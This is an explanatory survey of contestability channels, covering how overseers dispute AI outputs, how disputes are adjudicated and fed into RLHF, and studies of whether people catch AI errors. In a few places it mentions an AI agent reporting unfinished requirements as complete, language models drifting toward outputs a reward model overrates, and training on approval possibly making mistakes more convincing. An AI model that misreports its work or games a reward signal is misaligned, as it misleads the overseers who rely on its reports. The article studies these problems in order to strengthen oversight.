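# Contestability channels: how challenges to AI outputs are recorded, decided and used in training

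## What a contestability channel is

A contestability channel is a procedure that lets a person who oversees an AI system dispute one of its outputs, give reasons, obtain a ruling, and have the ruling change the system. That person may be a claims handler, a radiologist, a content moderator or a worker who rates a language model's answers. Software designers have studied parts of this procedure under the name "contestable AI", lawyers have studied them in the rules on appeals against automated decisions, and machine-learning engineers have studied them in the methods that train language models on human judgments. Few deployed systems combine these parts into one working process.

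### One claim, handled twice

Suppose an insurer uses a language model to assess travel claims. The model receives the policy, the claim form and any attachments, and writes a short assessment that ends in "pay" or "refuse". A claims handler reads each assessment before the insurer sends its decision. One traveller has cancelled a trip after an asthma attack, and the policy excludes any condition for which the customer had treatment in the twelve months before buying the policy. The attachments include a doctor's letter, written two months before the purchase, that mentions a course of steroids. The model counts the steroids as recent treatment and recommends refusal. The handler reads the letter as a summary of the traveller's medical history and thinks the steroids were part of a hospital stay three years earlier.

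She could change "refuse" to "pay" and open the next file. The traveller gets the money, and the insurer's database now holds the assessment, the new outcome, her user name and the time. This is an *override*, the replacement of an AI output without having to give a reason. A week later the model makes the same mistake with another doctor's letter, and a colleague in a hurry does not correct it.

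Or she could write down what is wrong. She notes that the date of the letter is not the date of the treatment, and points to the paragraph about the hospital stay and the clause on exclusions. A claim that a particular output is wrong, with stated grounds, is a *challenge*. It becomes a *dispute* once the insurer has recorded it and owes her a ruling. Her team leader finds the letter ambiguous and passes the dispute to a medical specialist, who has the authority to ask the doctor's surgery for records. Passing a dispute to someone with more authority, information or expertise is *escalation*. The specialist follows the insurer's written procedure, checks the records, finds that the handler was right and writes two sentences explaining why. Deciding a dispute by a stated procedure is *adjudication*. The insurer keeps a *dispute record* of the output, the grounds, the evidence, the checks,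 the ruling and the reasons for it. Its engineers then put the faulty assessment and a corrected one into the next training run, labelled to show which is better, and afterwards test the new model on other letters that describe old treatment.

The traveller gets paid either way, but the dispute takes much more of the insurer's staff time. It also puts the handler's own judgment under review. If the surgery's records had shown steroids in the spring, the specialist would have ruled against her, whereas an override would have let her mistake through unnoticed.

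If the refusal had been sent, the traveller could have asked the insurer to reconsider it. Such a request is an *appeal*, and it usually comes from the *decision subject*, the person the decision is about. The handler is an *overseer*, someone with a duty or a right to check the system's outputs.

### How the idea developed

Research on contestable AI goes back at least to 2017, when Tad Hirsch and colleagues published *Designing Contestability*, about a machine-learning tool that assesses and trains psychotherapists. They described contestability as "humans challenging machine predictions". They worried, among other things, that managers would use the tool as a crude measure of staff, which would harm therapists and patients. *Shaping Our Tools* (2020), a book chapter on predictive software in the professions, sets out their design principles from the project. Developers should introduce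 such a tool in phases, starting with expert users, and encourage those users to give feedback. Users should be able to see what a prediction is based on and contest the reasoning. Because some harms are visible only in the aggregate, users also need a way to "ask questions and record disagreements with system behavior", which is close to a dispute record.

The chapter discusses lawyers who use predictive coding, software that helps them find relevant documents in litigation. It criticizes explainable AI for leaving challenges to procedures outside the system, such as exception handling and appeals. A contestable system would accept challenges during ordinary work and learn from them: "Contestability allows professionals, not just data, to train systems." That fits the handler's situation well. However, the chapter describes contestable design as a research agenda at the time, and the existing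 tools it cites, such as Google's What-If Tool, show users how a model behaves but give them no way to file an objection.

Marco Almada applied the idea to data protection law in *Human intervention in automated decision-making* (2019). European law gives people a right to human intervention in some automated decisions, but Almada argued that people may lack the information they need to use this right, and that the human who intervenes may bring biases of their own. Almada proposed requiring a means of contesting at each stage of a system's life, rather than adding one at the end as others would. This would also let people contest the hypotheses and design choices behind a system before it has decided anything about them. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) reviews this literature and sorts it into work on contesting decisions after the fact, work on contesting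 beforehand, and work that combines the two.

*Put Dialectics into the Machine* (Sarra, 2020) argued that neither human intervention nor generic opposition to an outcome is enough to count as contesting it. The handler's override was human intervention, and a note saying only "I disagree" would have been generic opposition. Neither addresses the reasons for the refusal, so neither gives a reviewer anything to rule on.

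The most systematic attempt to assemble these ideas is the design framework that Alfrink (2022) presented in *Contestable AI by Design*, with Ianus Keller, Gerd Kortuem and Neelke Doorn. It has five system features, each tied to the people who make or use it:

- built-in safeguards, which developers create to constrain the system, for example a second, external system that opposes the first
- interactive controls, with which human controllers negotiate, correct or override decisions
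- explanations, including a justification of the decision
- intervention requests, through which decision subjects, or third parties on their behalf, ask for human review
- tools for scrutiny, such as documentation that links the system's norms to its implementation

The framework also includes six practices in addition to the features. An organisation anticipates harms and sets acceptance criteria before building anything. During design, it lets stakeholders argue over choices that are still open, which the framework calls an agonistic approach. It assures quality during development and again after deployment. It also educates users about the system's limits and opens the system to outside oversight.

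The practice most relevant to contestability channels is quality assurance after deployment, which includes feedback from corrections, appeals and additional contextual information. Alfrink also lists a feedback loop to training under interactive controls. The framework therefore outlines the whole path from a person's objection to a changed system. Decision subjects who object get a human review, but when a controller corrects an output, the framework has no equivalent step in which someone decides whether the correction was right before it becomes feedback.

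Practitioners had also done little to test the framework. Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2024) noted in *Envisioning Contestability Loops* that practitioners had evaluated little of the research on contestable AI, and set out to change that. They drew an infographic of how disputes could feed back into public-sector AI, and ran five workshops in which 18 practitioners used it to redesign an existing system. The workshops produced ten concept designs, which show that designers can work with the idea. Nobody built the systems, so the designs are not evidence that disputes improve a model.

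### Who objects, and what changes

*Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) distinguishes two aims that are easily confused because their names are so similar. Designing for *contestability*, in the paper's sense, lets expert users explore a machine-learning system and give it feedback so that decisions improve. Designing for *contestation* gives decision subjects the means to appeal, and may not involve any interaction with the system. The paper's example of contestation going wrong comes from Houston, where the school district evaluated teachers with a statistical method called EVAAS and ended some teachers' contracts based on the results. The vendor kept its source code and methodology secret. Twelve teachers and their union persuaded a court that this secrecy left them unable to challenge the terminations meaningfully. The teachers wanted a fair chance to defend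 their jobs, and making EVAAS more accurate was not part of their role.

Some recent definitions leave out the overseer. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) defines contestability as giving a decision subject, assumed to be a layperson, information on which to base a demand to revoke a past decision. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) also focuses on reversing decisions, and distinguishes contesting a decision from seeking recourse. Someone who contests a decision believes it was wrong, while someone who seeks recourse accepts that it was correct but wants a different result, like a loan applicant who asks how much debt to pay off to qualify.

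That last distinction is also useful for overseers. A claims handler who agrees that the policy excludes a claim but pays it as a gesture of goodwill has overridden the model without challenging its output.

*Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (Moreira, Palatkina et al., 2025) formally defines a challenge to an AI decision as successful if somebody corrects the decision straight away or if the system itself adapts, for instance through a model update, a revision of the data or an audit. A challenge can therefore succeed without changing the system, as when an insurer pays every traveller whose objection it upholds but never changes its model. The paper does distinguish these outcomes when it scores contestable systems on eight properties. One property is adaptivity, for which a system gets 0 if it stays static after challenges, 1 if it makes reactive adjustments and 2 if it learns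 continuously. A static system can still score points on the other seven.

Public administration has long split this work between institutions. Lyons and colleagues describe how, in Australia, a person can ask for review of a decision that affects them, while the Ombudsman can investigate systemic faults that may not be visible in any single case. They expect that reviewing algorithmic decisions one at a time may likewise never reveal a bias that runs through all of them. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) proposes connecting individual and systemic review through petitions for amendment, periodic reviews of recurring issues, and public statements on how appeals have refined policy. These measures change rules and need not involve training. After a dozen disputes about doctors' letters, for example, the insurer could add a line to the model's instructions telling it to look for the date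 of treatment. If the fault lies in the model's learned behaviour and an instruction does not fix it, the ruling has to be used in training.

### How human judgments train a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way to do this. It trains a language model to produce outputs that a second model predicts people will prefer.

1. Developers start with a language model that already writes fluent text and follows instructions.
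2. The model produces two outputs for the same input, and a person marks the better one. The two outputs and the label make up a *preference pair*.
3. From many such pairs the developers train a *reward model*, which takes an input and an output and returns a single number, the score. Outputs that people would probably prefer should score higher.
4. The language model writes new outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. A penalty usually keeps it from drifting too far from its starting point, because under enough pressure it will find outputs that the reward model overrates.

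In the last step, the reward model replaces the people who labelled the pairs, so no person needs to look at the outputs. The labellers' mistakes can then spread to inputs they never saw.

To get from labels to scores, developers commonly use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. If the reward model gives outputs A and B the scores r_A and r_B, then

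P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(r_A - r_B)))

Equal scores give a probability of one half. Only the difference between the scores counts, so adding ten points to both changes nothing.

Let A be the corrected assessment of the asthma claim and B the mistaken refusal, and suppose the reward model initially scores them r_A = 0.5 and r_B = 2.0. The difference r_A - r_B is -1.5, and exp(1.5) is about 4.48, so the model gives a probability of 1/5.48, or about 0.18, that a person would prefer A to B. The specialist's ruling labels A as preferred. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that label, here about 1.70. If the scores were swapped, the penalty would be about 0.20. Training reduces the penalty by raising r_A relative to r_B, and the scores of similar assessments tend to move as well.

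The difficulty is determining which assessments count as similar. The formula includes which assessment won, but not why. From this one pair, the reward model might learn that a letter's date differs from a treatment date, that asthma claims should be paid, or merely that longer assessments are better. The calculation would have been identical if the engineers had built the same pair from the handler's silent override. For the ruling and its reasons to improve training, developers have to use them in some other way, such as in choosing which pairs to include or how to write the corrected output.

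### The stages of the loop

The handler's dispute went through five stages: raise, record, decide, train and test. Most proposals concentrate on the first three. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), for instance, specifies a workflow for group deliberations in which a language model drafts the text. To raise a challenge, a participant flags a clause that misrepresents their contribution, attaches the original and explains the problem in at most 100 words. Each participant gets three challenges a round, and members of underrepresented groups get more. In the worked example, the contribution was about wheelchair-accessible vehicles, but the clause mentions "inclusive design" and omits the vehicles. The system then offers two or three new wordings. The target review time is four hours, and unresolved disputes go to human facilitators. A log keeps every challenge and its resolution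 for governance audit. The remedy is limited to a better clause in that one document.

Training begins after such a workflow ends, when developers use the ruling to change the model that produced the output. Tests then have to show whether the change helped. Rerunning the asthma claim would show little, because the new model may have memorized that answer. The insurer needs doctors' letters that were not used in training. Some should describe treatment that really was recent, in case the model has learned to pay every claim.

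## What an overseer needs to challenge an output

To challenge an output, an overseer has to notice that something is wrong and then find grounds that a reviewer can check. Many true criticisms of a model don't show that it got a particular case wrong. Even if the claims handler had shown that her insurer's model often misreads medical letters, the specialist would still have had to find out whether it had misread this one.

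### Four levels of error

Timo Freiesleben, Kristof Meding and Gunnar König give an exact account of this problem in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*. They write about people who contest decisions about themselves, but a bank employee who checks a model's decisions faces the same question of proof. Suppose the bank lends only if the model puts an applicant's probability of repaying above 0.8. The threshold expresses how much risk of a wrong decision the bank accepts. An objection to one of its refusals can then reach four levels, from the strongest to the weakest:

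- *normative contestability*: the decision does not fit the fact the bank cares about, because this applicant would have repaid
- *epistemic contestability*: the decision does not fit the applicant's true data, because people with such data repay with a probability of, say, 0.85
- *somewhere contestability*: the model makes an epistemically wrong decision for some set of data close to the applicant's
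- *somewhere inaccuracy*: the model's probability estimate is off for some set of data close to the applicant's, even if the resulting decision is right

A refusal can be epistemically right but normatively wrong, as when all the evidence is against an applicant who later wins the lottery and repays. The paper uses the bank's own standards throughout and does not consider objections to the threshold itself or to the bank's idea of a good customer.

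If the bank's data is accurate, any epistemically contestable decision is also somewhere contestable, and any somewhere contestable decision comes from a model that is somewhere inaccurate. Neither implication holds in reverse. Most models make errors somewhere, so proof of a nearby error gives a reviewer little reason to change a particular decision.

### What explanations reveal

Researchers often recommend explanations as the way to contest a decision. An explanation is supposed to show how the model behaves, so that a person can compare this with common sense and spot a mistake where the two conflict. Freiesleben and his co-authors test this idea on three popular explanation methods, all of which vary a model's inputs and observe its outputs.

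A *counterfactual explanation* is a small change to the input that would have changed the decision. In the paper's example, a model trained on German credit records refuses an applicant who asks for a loan of 1,344. The model would have approved the loan if she had asked for 38 more. This example came from a search of all the refused applicants for the smallest such change, using a model deliberately allowed to overfit. The model classified about 68% of test cases correctly, while approving everyone would have been correct in about 70%.

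The applicant has good reason to be suspicious, since two nearly identical requests should get the same answer. But suppose people like her have a 0.70 probability of repaying either loan. A bank that requires a probability of 0.8 should then refuse both, so the model was right to refuse her request. Its mistake is that it would approve the larger loan.

*LIME* (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) makes many small changes to the input and fits a simple linear formula to the model's outputs. Each feature's weight shows whether increasing that feature raises or lowers the estimate. For the same applicant, LIME gave the loan amount a positive weight, so a larger loan appeared to make her safer. If larger loans are in fact riskier, and the formula fits the model closely enough, some of the model's estimates nearby must be wrong. The decisions may still all be right, even if every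 estimate is wrong. For another applicant, the estimate might rise with the loan amount from 0.60 to 0.65 while the true probability falls from 0.70 to 0.68, and refusing the loan would be right at every amount.

An *anchor* is a set of conditions under which the model almost always gives the same decision for similar inputs. A simpler model in the paper refused all applicants in certain current-account categories who wanted a loan for more than 31 months. This conflicts with a rule of thumb that applicants with enough savings should get long loans. If the rule of thumb is correct, the model wrongly refuses some applicants who fit both the anchor and the rule of thumb. The paper again concludes that this proves only that the model is wrong about some similar applicant, not necessarily the one whose decision is under review.

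For anchors, that conclusion depends on a detail of the paper's counterexample, in which the person contesting the decision does not meet the conditions of the human rule. Someone who does meet them has a much better case. If the rule makes a certain level of savings sufficient for approval, and she has that much, the refusal was wrong. But she can show this from her savings and the rule alone, and the anchor adds only a clue to the cause of the error. Claims handlers are often in this position because they work from written rules. Under the travel policy, for example, treatment from three years earlier does not count, whatever an explanation reveals about the model.

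Rules of thumb can also be false. A bank may rightly lend to an 18-year-old and refuse a 17-year-old whose data are otherwise identical.

### Evidence for reversing a decision

The paper proposes three other kinds of evidence: incorrect inputs, overruling evidence and disagreement between equally good models. Suppose the bank's model estimates an applicant's probability of repaying at 0.74, and the bank refuses her a loan.

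Her file may contain a court judgment against somebody else with the same name. If she proves this, and the model returns 0.86 for the corrected file, the bank should lend to her. The bank could refuse only by doubting the model it uses for its other decisions. To make this case, she needs to see the data the bank holds about her and run the model on corrected values, which the paper calls *what-if* access.

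The handler's challenge to the asthma refusal is of this kind because it corrects the date of treatment. An overseer can check a credit model's fixed list of inputs one by one, but a language model that reads whole documents has no such list. The handler therefore had to work out from the written assessment which fact the model had got wrong.

Every entry in the applicant's file may be correct, but the model has no field for the permanent employment contract she has just signed. The paper calls such facts *overruling evidence* and appeals to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's principle that beliefs should rest on all the available evidence. A student whose work a detector flags as cheating could likewise produce early drafts and handwritten notes. Because the bank has no model that takes the contract into account, the applicant has to persuade an employee that it lifts her from 0.74 to above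 0.8. The paper predicts that this will end in negotiation.

A theorem in the paper supports the principle. It states that extra evidence never raises the expected number of wrong decisions for a decision maker who predicts as well as the data allow. This is true for a threshold of one half but can fail for others. Suppose a bank's approval threshold is between 0.7 and 0.85, and 100 applicants each repay with a probability of 0.85. The bank approves them all, and on average 15 don't repay. New evidence then separates 50 who are certain to repay from 50 who repay with a probability of 0.7. The bank now refuses the riskier 50, of whom 35 on average would have repaid, so the expected number of wrong decisions rises from 15 to 35.

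The bank has still gained by its own standards. A threshold of 0.8 makes sense if a default is four times as bad as turning away a good customer. If each lost customer counts as 1, then 15 defaults count as 60 and 35 lost customers count as 35. Extra evidence reduces the expected harm from errors, which is reason enough to consider it, but it does not always reduce the number of errors.

The remaining kind of evidence is *predictive multiplicity*, in which equally good models disagree about the same person. Suppose the bank trains 100 models on the same data, with the same methods but different random starting points, and 70 of them refuse the applicant while 30 approve her. If refusal is correct, 30% of the models are wrong about her. If approval is correct, 70% are. In general,

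P(a model is wrong about her) ≥ min(share that approve, share that refuse)

so here the probability is at least 30%. This assumes that her data are accurate and that the bank has no good reason to prefer the model it happens to use.

The paper counts this as evidence that can warrant reversal, but it seems better suited to starting a review. The smaller of the two shares can never exceed one half, and in this example most of the models output a refusal. The result shows that the outcome for the applicant depended partly on chance, but not that the bank should have lent. Training the extra models is also expensive, and an overseer would need engineers to do it.

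### When an explanation is enough

Whether an explanation is enough to support a challenge depends on what it has to prove. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Alice Huang and Thomas Grote distinguish evidence sufficient to trigger a review from evidence sufficient to overturn a decision, and define contestability by the lower standard. The applicant who could have had her loan by asking for 38 more easily meets that standard, because her counterfactual shows a serious possibility of error and a reviewer can investigate the rest. A contestability channel can work in the same way, as when the handler had a plausible reading of the letter and the specialist obtained the surgery's records.

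Huang and Grote also describe cases in which a counterfactual may be enough to contest a decision without further evidence. If an employer's model would have offered a rejected applicant an interview had he been white, its dependence on race is itself grounds for objecting. Freiesleben and his co-authors set such ethical grounds aside.

Other discrimination claims need more than a counterfactual. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, failed to get low-skill service jobs after scoring badly on personality tests. A counterfactual could show that he was denied an interview because of his test results. He would also have had to show that his illness explained the scores and had little bearing on the work.

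The applicant also needs the right counterfactual. A model might still reject a Black woman if only her race or only her sex were different, yet accept her if both were. With ten yes-or-no characteristics, there are 1,023 combinations of changes to check, and an employer could disclose only the harmless ones. Huang and Grote therefore propose letting people test a limited number of counterfactuals of their own. The other paper recommends similar what-if access for finding incorrect inputs, although the two papers disagree about how much counterfactuals prove.

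### Systems that recompute the verdict

Argumentation systems go further than explanations because they calculate the verdict from the reasons. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, had a language model write arguments for and against a claim and give each a *base score* between 0 and 1 for its strength. The system then uses a fixed formula to compute the strength of the claim, and labels the claim true if the result is above 0.5. Anyone who disagrees can add an argument or change a score, and the system recomputes the verdict. On three sets of test questions, the method performed about as well as asking the model directly.

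The formula is called DF-QuAD, for discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate. It first combines all the arguments that attack the claim into one number, v_a, and all those that support it into another, v_s. For attackers with strengths a_1, a_2 and so on,

v_a = 1 - (1 - a_1)(1 - a_2)...

and v_s follows in the same way from the supporters. With no attackers or no supporters, the corresponding number is 0. If the claim has base score b, its final strength is

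- b - b(v_a - v_s) if the attack is stronger
- b + (1 - b)(v_s - v_a) if the support is stronger
- b if they are equal.

Suppose the claim is "the insurer should pay for the cancelled trip", with a base score of 0.5. An argument against it, scored 0.6, is that the doctor's letter shows recent steroid treatment. An argument for it, scored 0.4, is that the traveller cancelled because of a medical emergency. The argument against is stronger by 0.2, so the claim scores 0.5 - 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.40, and the insurer refuses to pay. The handler then adds a second argument for the claim, scored 0.5, that the steroids were from a hospital stay three years earlier. The combined support becomes 1 - (1 - 0.4) × (1 - 0.5) = 0.70, which exceeds the argument against by 0.1, so the claim now scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, and the insurer pays.

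She could also have used the same fact to attack the mistaken argument about the letter. That argument's score would fall from 0.6 to 0.6 - 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, and the claim would again score 0.55. With other numbers, the two methods could give the claim different scores. Attacking the mistaken argument has the advantage of marking which reason was wrong.

Any score above one third for the handler's new supporter would have changed the verdict, and a lower score would not have. Whoever sets the score therefore decides the dispute. Recomputing the verdict guarantees that a challenge affects the calculation, but does not check whether the challenge is true.

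*Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that starts from the verdict a person wants and adjusts the weights on attacks and supports between arguments until the system produces that verdict. This suits film recommendations, one of the paper's examples, where the weights express a viewer's taste, but an insurer would need an independent reason for each change to the weights.

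In Freedman and colleagues' system, a correction affects only one case. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) extends the approach so that corrections carry over to later cases. Its system, ArgEval, uses a language model to turn policy documents into a shared set of arguments for and against each option, and specifies when each argument applies. The researchers tested it on treatment for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. One argument against a treatment applies if the tumour involves brain areas that control functions such as speech, or if the patient scores below 50 on a standard scale of everyday functioning. For a new patient, the system extracts the relevant facts, drops the arguments whose conditions do not hold, and computes a strength for each treatment.

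A doctor who corrects a shared argument changes the recommendation for every later patient to whom it applies, without retraining. In one case study, correcting the system on a single patient's case substantially improved its overall performance, but a mistaken correction would apply just as widely.

Dejl and colleagues call the explanations from such systems "faithful by construction", and contrast them with the step-by-step reasoning that language models write out, which can omit factors that affected the answer. This is accurate for the final calculation, because the verdict follows from the displayed arguments and scores. But a language model supplied those arguments and scores, and the calculation does not show why the argument about the letter got 0.6 instead of 0.3. The handler can correct the score without learning what produced it. Policy documents help, because a doctor can compare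 ArgEval's arguments with the guideline they came from. If an insurer kept its ordinary model and asked it for a list of arguments afterwards, the verdict would not depend on the list, so the insurer would not get even this limited guarantee.

### Whether people notice errors

All of these tools assume somebody suspects a mistake. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption with 36 people who used an AI coding agent on six short Python tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it contained an error that made the automatic checks fail, and in the remaining two it contained a *silent defect*, an error the checks did not detect. The researchers told participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants could read and edit the code, run their own examples and question the agent.

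They fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result. The researchers also traced where each attempt ended:

| What the participant did | Silent defects |
|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory checks | 6 |
| Made general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible but different problem | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
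| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Most failures happened before the overseer had anything to put in a challenge. One program was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the error, because the balance should have been zero, and would have produced evidence a reviewer could verify. Asking the agent to check its work might not have exposed it.

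Participants seldom knew they had missed something. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Knowledge of the field helped. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round. The researchers then showed them their results, and they fixed 51% in the second round. They were no more likely to make extra checks, but they aimed their checks better and were better at interpreting what the checks showed. Practice may explain part of the gain.

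A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. This result is tentative because the second group had only six people. The tasks were also short and artificial, and detection rates ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks. The study is therefore weak evidence of how often programmers miss errors in ordinary work, where training on human approval may also have made a model's mistakes more convincing.

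*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies at Microsoft Research, with 12 participants each, that tested several ways of displaying an agent's work. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser and displays a record of its steps. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it, and only three participants noticed.

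The researchers next compared three kinds of summary. Participants recognized 39% of wrong answers as wrong when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the formats, so their difficulty may explain part of the gap. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A mistake in carrying out a sensible plan can be hard to notice, as when the insurer's model checked for recent treatment but got the date wrong.

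For the last study, the researchers linked the requirements and assumptions to the evidence in the agent's record. Participants who correctly rejected a wrong answer took about 230 seconds on average, compared with 271 for the ordinary display. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 77% compared with 73%. But when participants wrongly accepted an answer, their average confidence was higher, at 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6. The researchers suspect this was because of the green ticks next to completed requirements. They had added the ticks by hand based on the agent's own account, so requirements the agent wrongly reported as complete also got ticks. All these estimates are uncertain because the study had so few participants.

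Wan, Belo and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* that an explanation can also draw a person's attention to the feature on which the person and the model disagree, and away from other relevant features. They ran a field experiment with counselors at a public employment service.

The people best placed to notice an error sometimes work outside the organisation that runs the system. In *Humans-in-the-Contestability-Loop*, Schmude, Pahr and colleagues (2026) worked with social counselors to design an interface for contesting the results of a welfare fraud detection system. The counselors prioritised information about the procedure and tools for exploring the model's predictions. They wanted explanations to be short and sensitive to how the information would affect a client emotionally. Conversational explanations let them ask whatever a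 case required, but the researchers found that human intervention remained crucial.

Harvard CRCS's *Contestability on the Margins* describes similar needs where no algorithm was involved. The researchers interviewed 44 people about refusals of housing assistance in the United States and India. Applicants needed to know why an agency had refused them, but many were afraid to object or lacked the legal knowledge to do so. Lawyers, social workers and charity staff helped them build a case and made sure that officials responded. Some US applicants had the right to explain the circumstances of a criminal record before the agency could refuse them because of it, so the agency could consider evidence against a refusal before anyone had to contest one.

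## What an override teaches when no reason is given

An overseer who spots an error often corrects it without giving a reason, because writing one down takes time and many systems have nowhere to record it. The software usually still stores the system's output next to what the person did instead, and these pairs accumulate quickly. In *Learning from Disagreement*, Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026) estimate that a clinician with 200 chronically ill patients would respond to 400 to 600 recommendations from an AI system each week. At that rate, fifty such clinicians would produce at least half a million records in six months. The records cost little extra, and they come from people doing the real task rather than paid annotators judging examples on a screen.

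To train on overrides, developers have to assume that people override wrong outputs more often than right ones. There is good evidence for this, at least where overseers have their own view of the case. Developers also have to work out from the record what was wrong with the output, which is much harder.

### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect need an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a statistical tool that displays a risk score from 1 to 20. The tool also labels a call "mandatory" if it predicts a high enough risk that a child will have to leave home. A worker needs a supervisor's approval to close such a call without an investigation.

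A software fault made the tool misread some of its data, often as zeros, so some of the scores it displayed were too high or too low. Researchers later calculated the correct scores. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers sent almost 60% for investigation when the correct score was higher than the displayed one, and around 30% otherwise. The extra investigations were often worthwhile. After a home visit, the agency offered services in more than half of the cases with an understated score, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

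Workers were worse at noticing scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale. They sent for investigation 66% of all calls labelled mandatory and 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake, so they overrode 34% of these labels overall and 43% of the mistaken ones. By Bayes' rule, an override multiplied the probability that the label was a mistake by 0.43/0.34, or about 1.26. If a fifth of the labels had been mistaken, about a quarter of the overridden ones would have been. An engineer looking for a calculation error behind every override would usually not have found one. Many overrides of correct labels may still have been sensible, because a worker also considers things the score leaves out, such as a recent investigation of the same family.

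The workers had some advantages that other overseers lack. They had heard the call, could open the records that the tool had misread, and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The researchers think all of this helped, but they analysed past decisions and could not vary the conditions to test this.

Agreement between experts might be stronger evidence than a single override. In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) looked for signs of agreement in hotline data where only one worker had assessed each call. They trained a model to predict the workers' decisions and estimated how much each worker's past decisions had influenced each prediction. A confident prediction that depends on many workers suggests that they would have agreed. For those calls, the final model learned from the workers' decisions,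 and for the rest it learned from whether the child was later removed from home. This significantly improved precision on risky cases that removal from home does not capture. The method works only if agreement is a sign that the workers are right. The researchers warn that workers may share a mistaken belief or a bias, and that a lone worker who sees the problem would have little influence on the result.

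### Corrections that come late

Robotics researchers also train systems on human interventions. A person watches a robot, takes over the controls when it gets into trouble, and hands them back. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people doing this with simulated robots. Participants tended to take over after the robot had made no progress for a while, so its last movement before a takeover was often no worse than its other movements. Their corrections were generally worse than the actions the fully trained robot chose in the same situations.

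One method for training robots uses human corrections as hints about what to try. During training, the robot gets a small bonus for what happens while a person is in control, and the bonus matters less as people intervene less. The method keeps the bonus from spreading back to the moments before the takeover, because the robot could otherwise learn to value the mistakes that made the person step in. It achieved success rates 10–50% higher than competing methods.

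A related experiment shows how much it matters which moments are used for training. *When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026) describes a detector that signals when a robot arm's ordinary behaviour needs adjusting. A version trained on the moments during human corrections did not activate in any of ten test runs without a person. A version trained on the moments just before the corrections activated in all ten, although on one task it caught only 17 of the 36 points at which a person had stepped in.

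The claims handler's override similarly doesn't show where the model went wrong. She changed the last word of the assessment, but the model made its mistake earlier, when it dated the steroids.

### What doctors mean when they dismiss an alert

Medical software that warns doctors about a prescription provides a much larger body of overrides. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which doctors overrode 46.2% to 96.2% of alerts. Depending on the study, expert reviewers judged 29.4% to 100% of the overrides appropriate. The 29.4% comes from *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, a study of drugs that can harm the kidneys, in which reviewers approved of 85 of 289 overrides. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, only 28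 of 382 alerts (7.3%) were clinically relevant, though the researchers had deliberately chosen drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode. A log of clicks looks much the same in both hospitals, so it doesn't show whether the doctor or the alert was wrong.

The design of an alert affects the response too. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports that one hospital's checking system intercepted 97% of prescriptions that set off a mandatory alert, 54% of those that set off a warning and 1% of those that set off a reminder. The mandatory alerts presumably covered more serious problems, but a developer who reads only the overrides cannot separate the effect of the alert's design from that of the problem's seriousness.

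Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025) had better information in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* because their software made doctors choose a reason. The alerts advised primary care doctors to start or increase a blood pressure drug for patients with chronic kidney disease. Doctors overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts (59.6%). For 650 of the 742, they said they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. If they meant what they selected and weren't just closing the window, most of the overrides were decisions to wait.

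The advice also seems to have had an effect, since doctors who saw the alerts placed orders in line with them 49.9% of the time, compared with 34.6% in a comparison group. Training a model to treat all 742 overrides as votes against the drugs would have misrepresented what these doctors thought. Acceptances were not fully reliable either, because in four cases a doctor appears to have ordered a drug by mistake. One of these came to light when a patient found an unfamiliar medicine on a visit summary.

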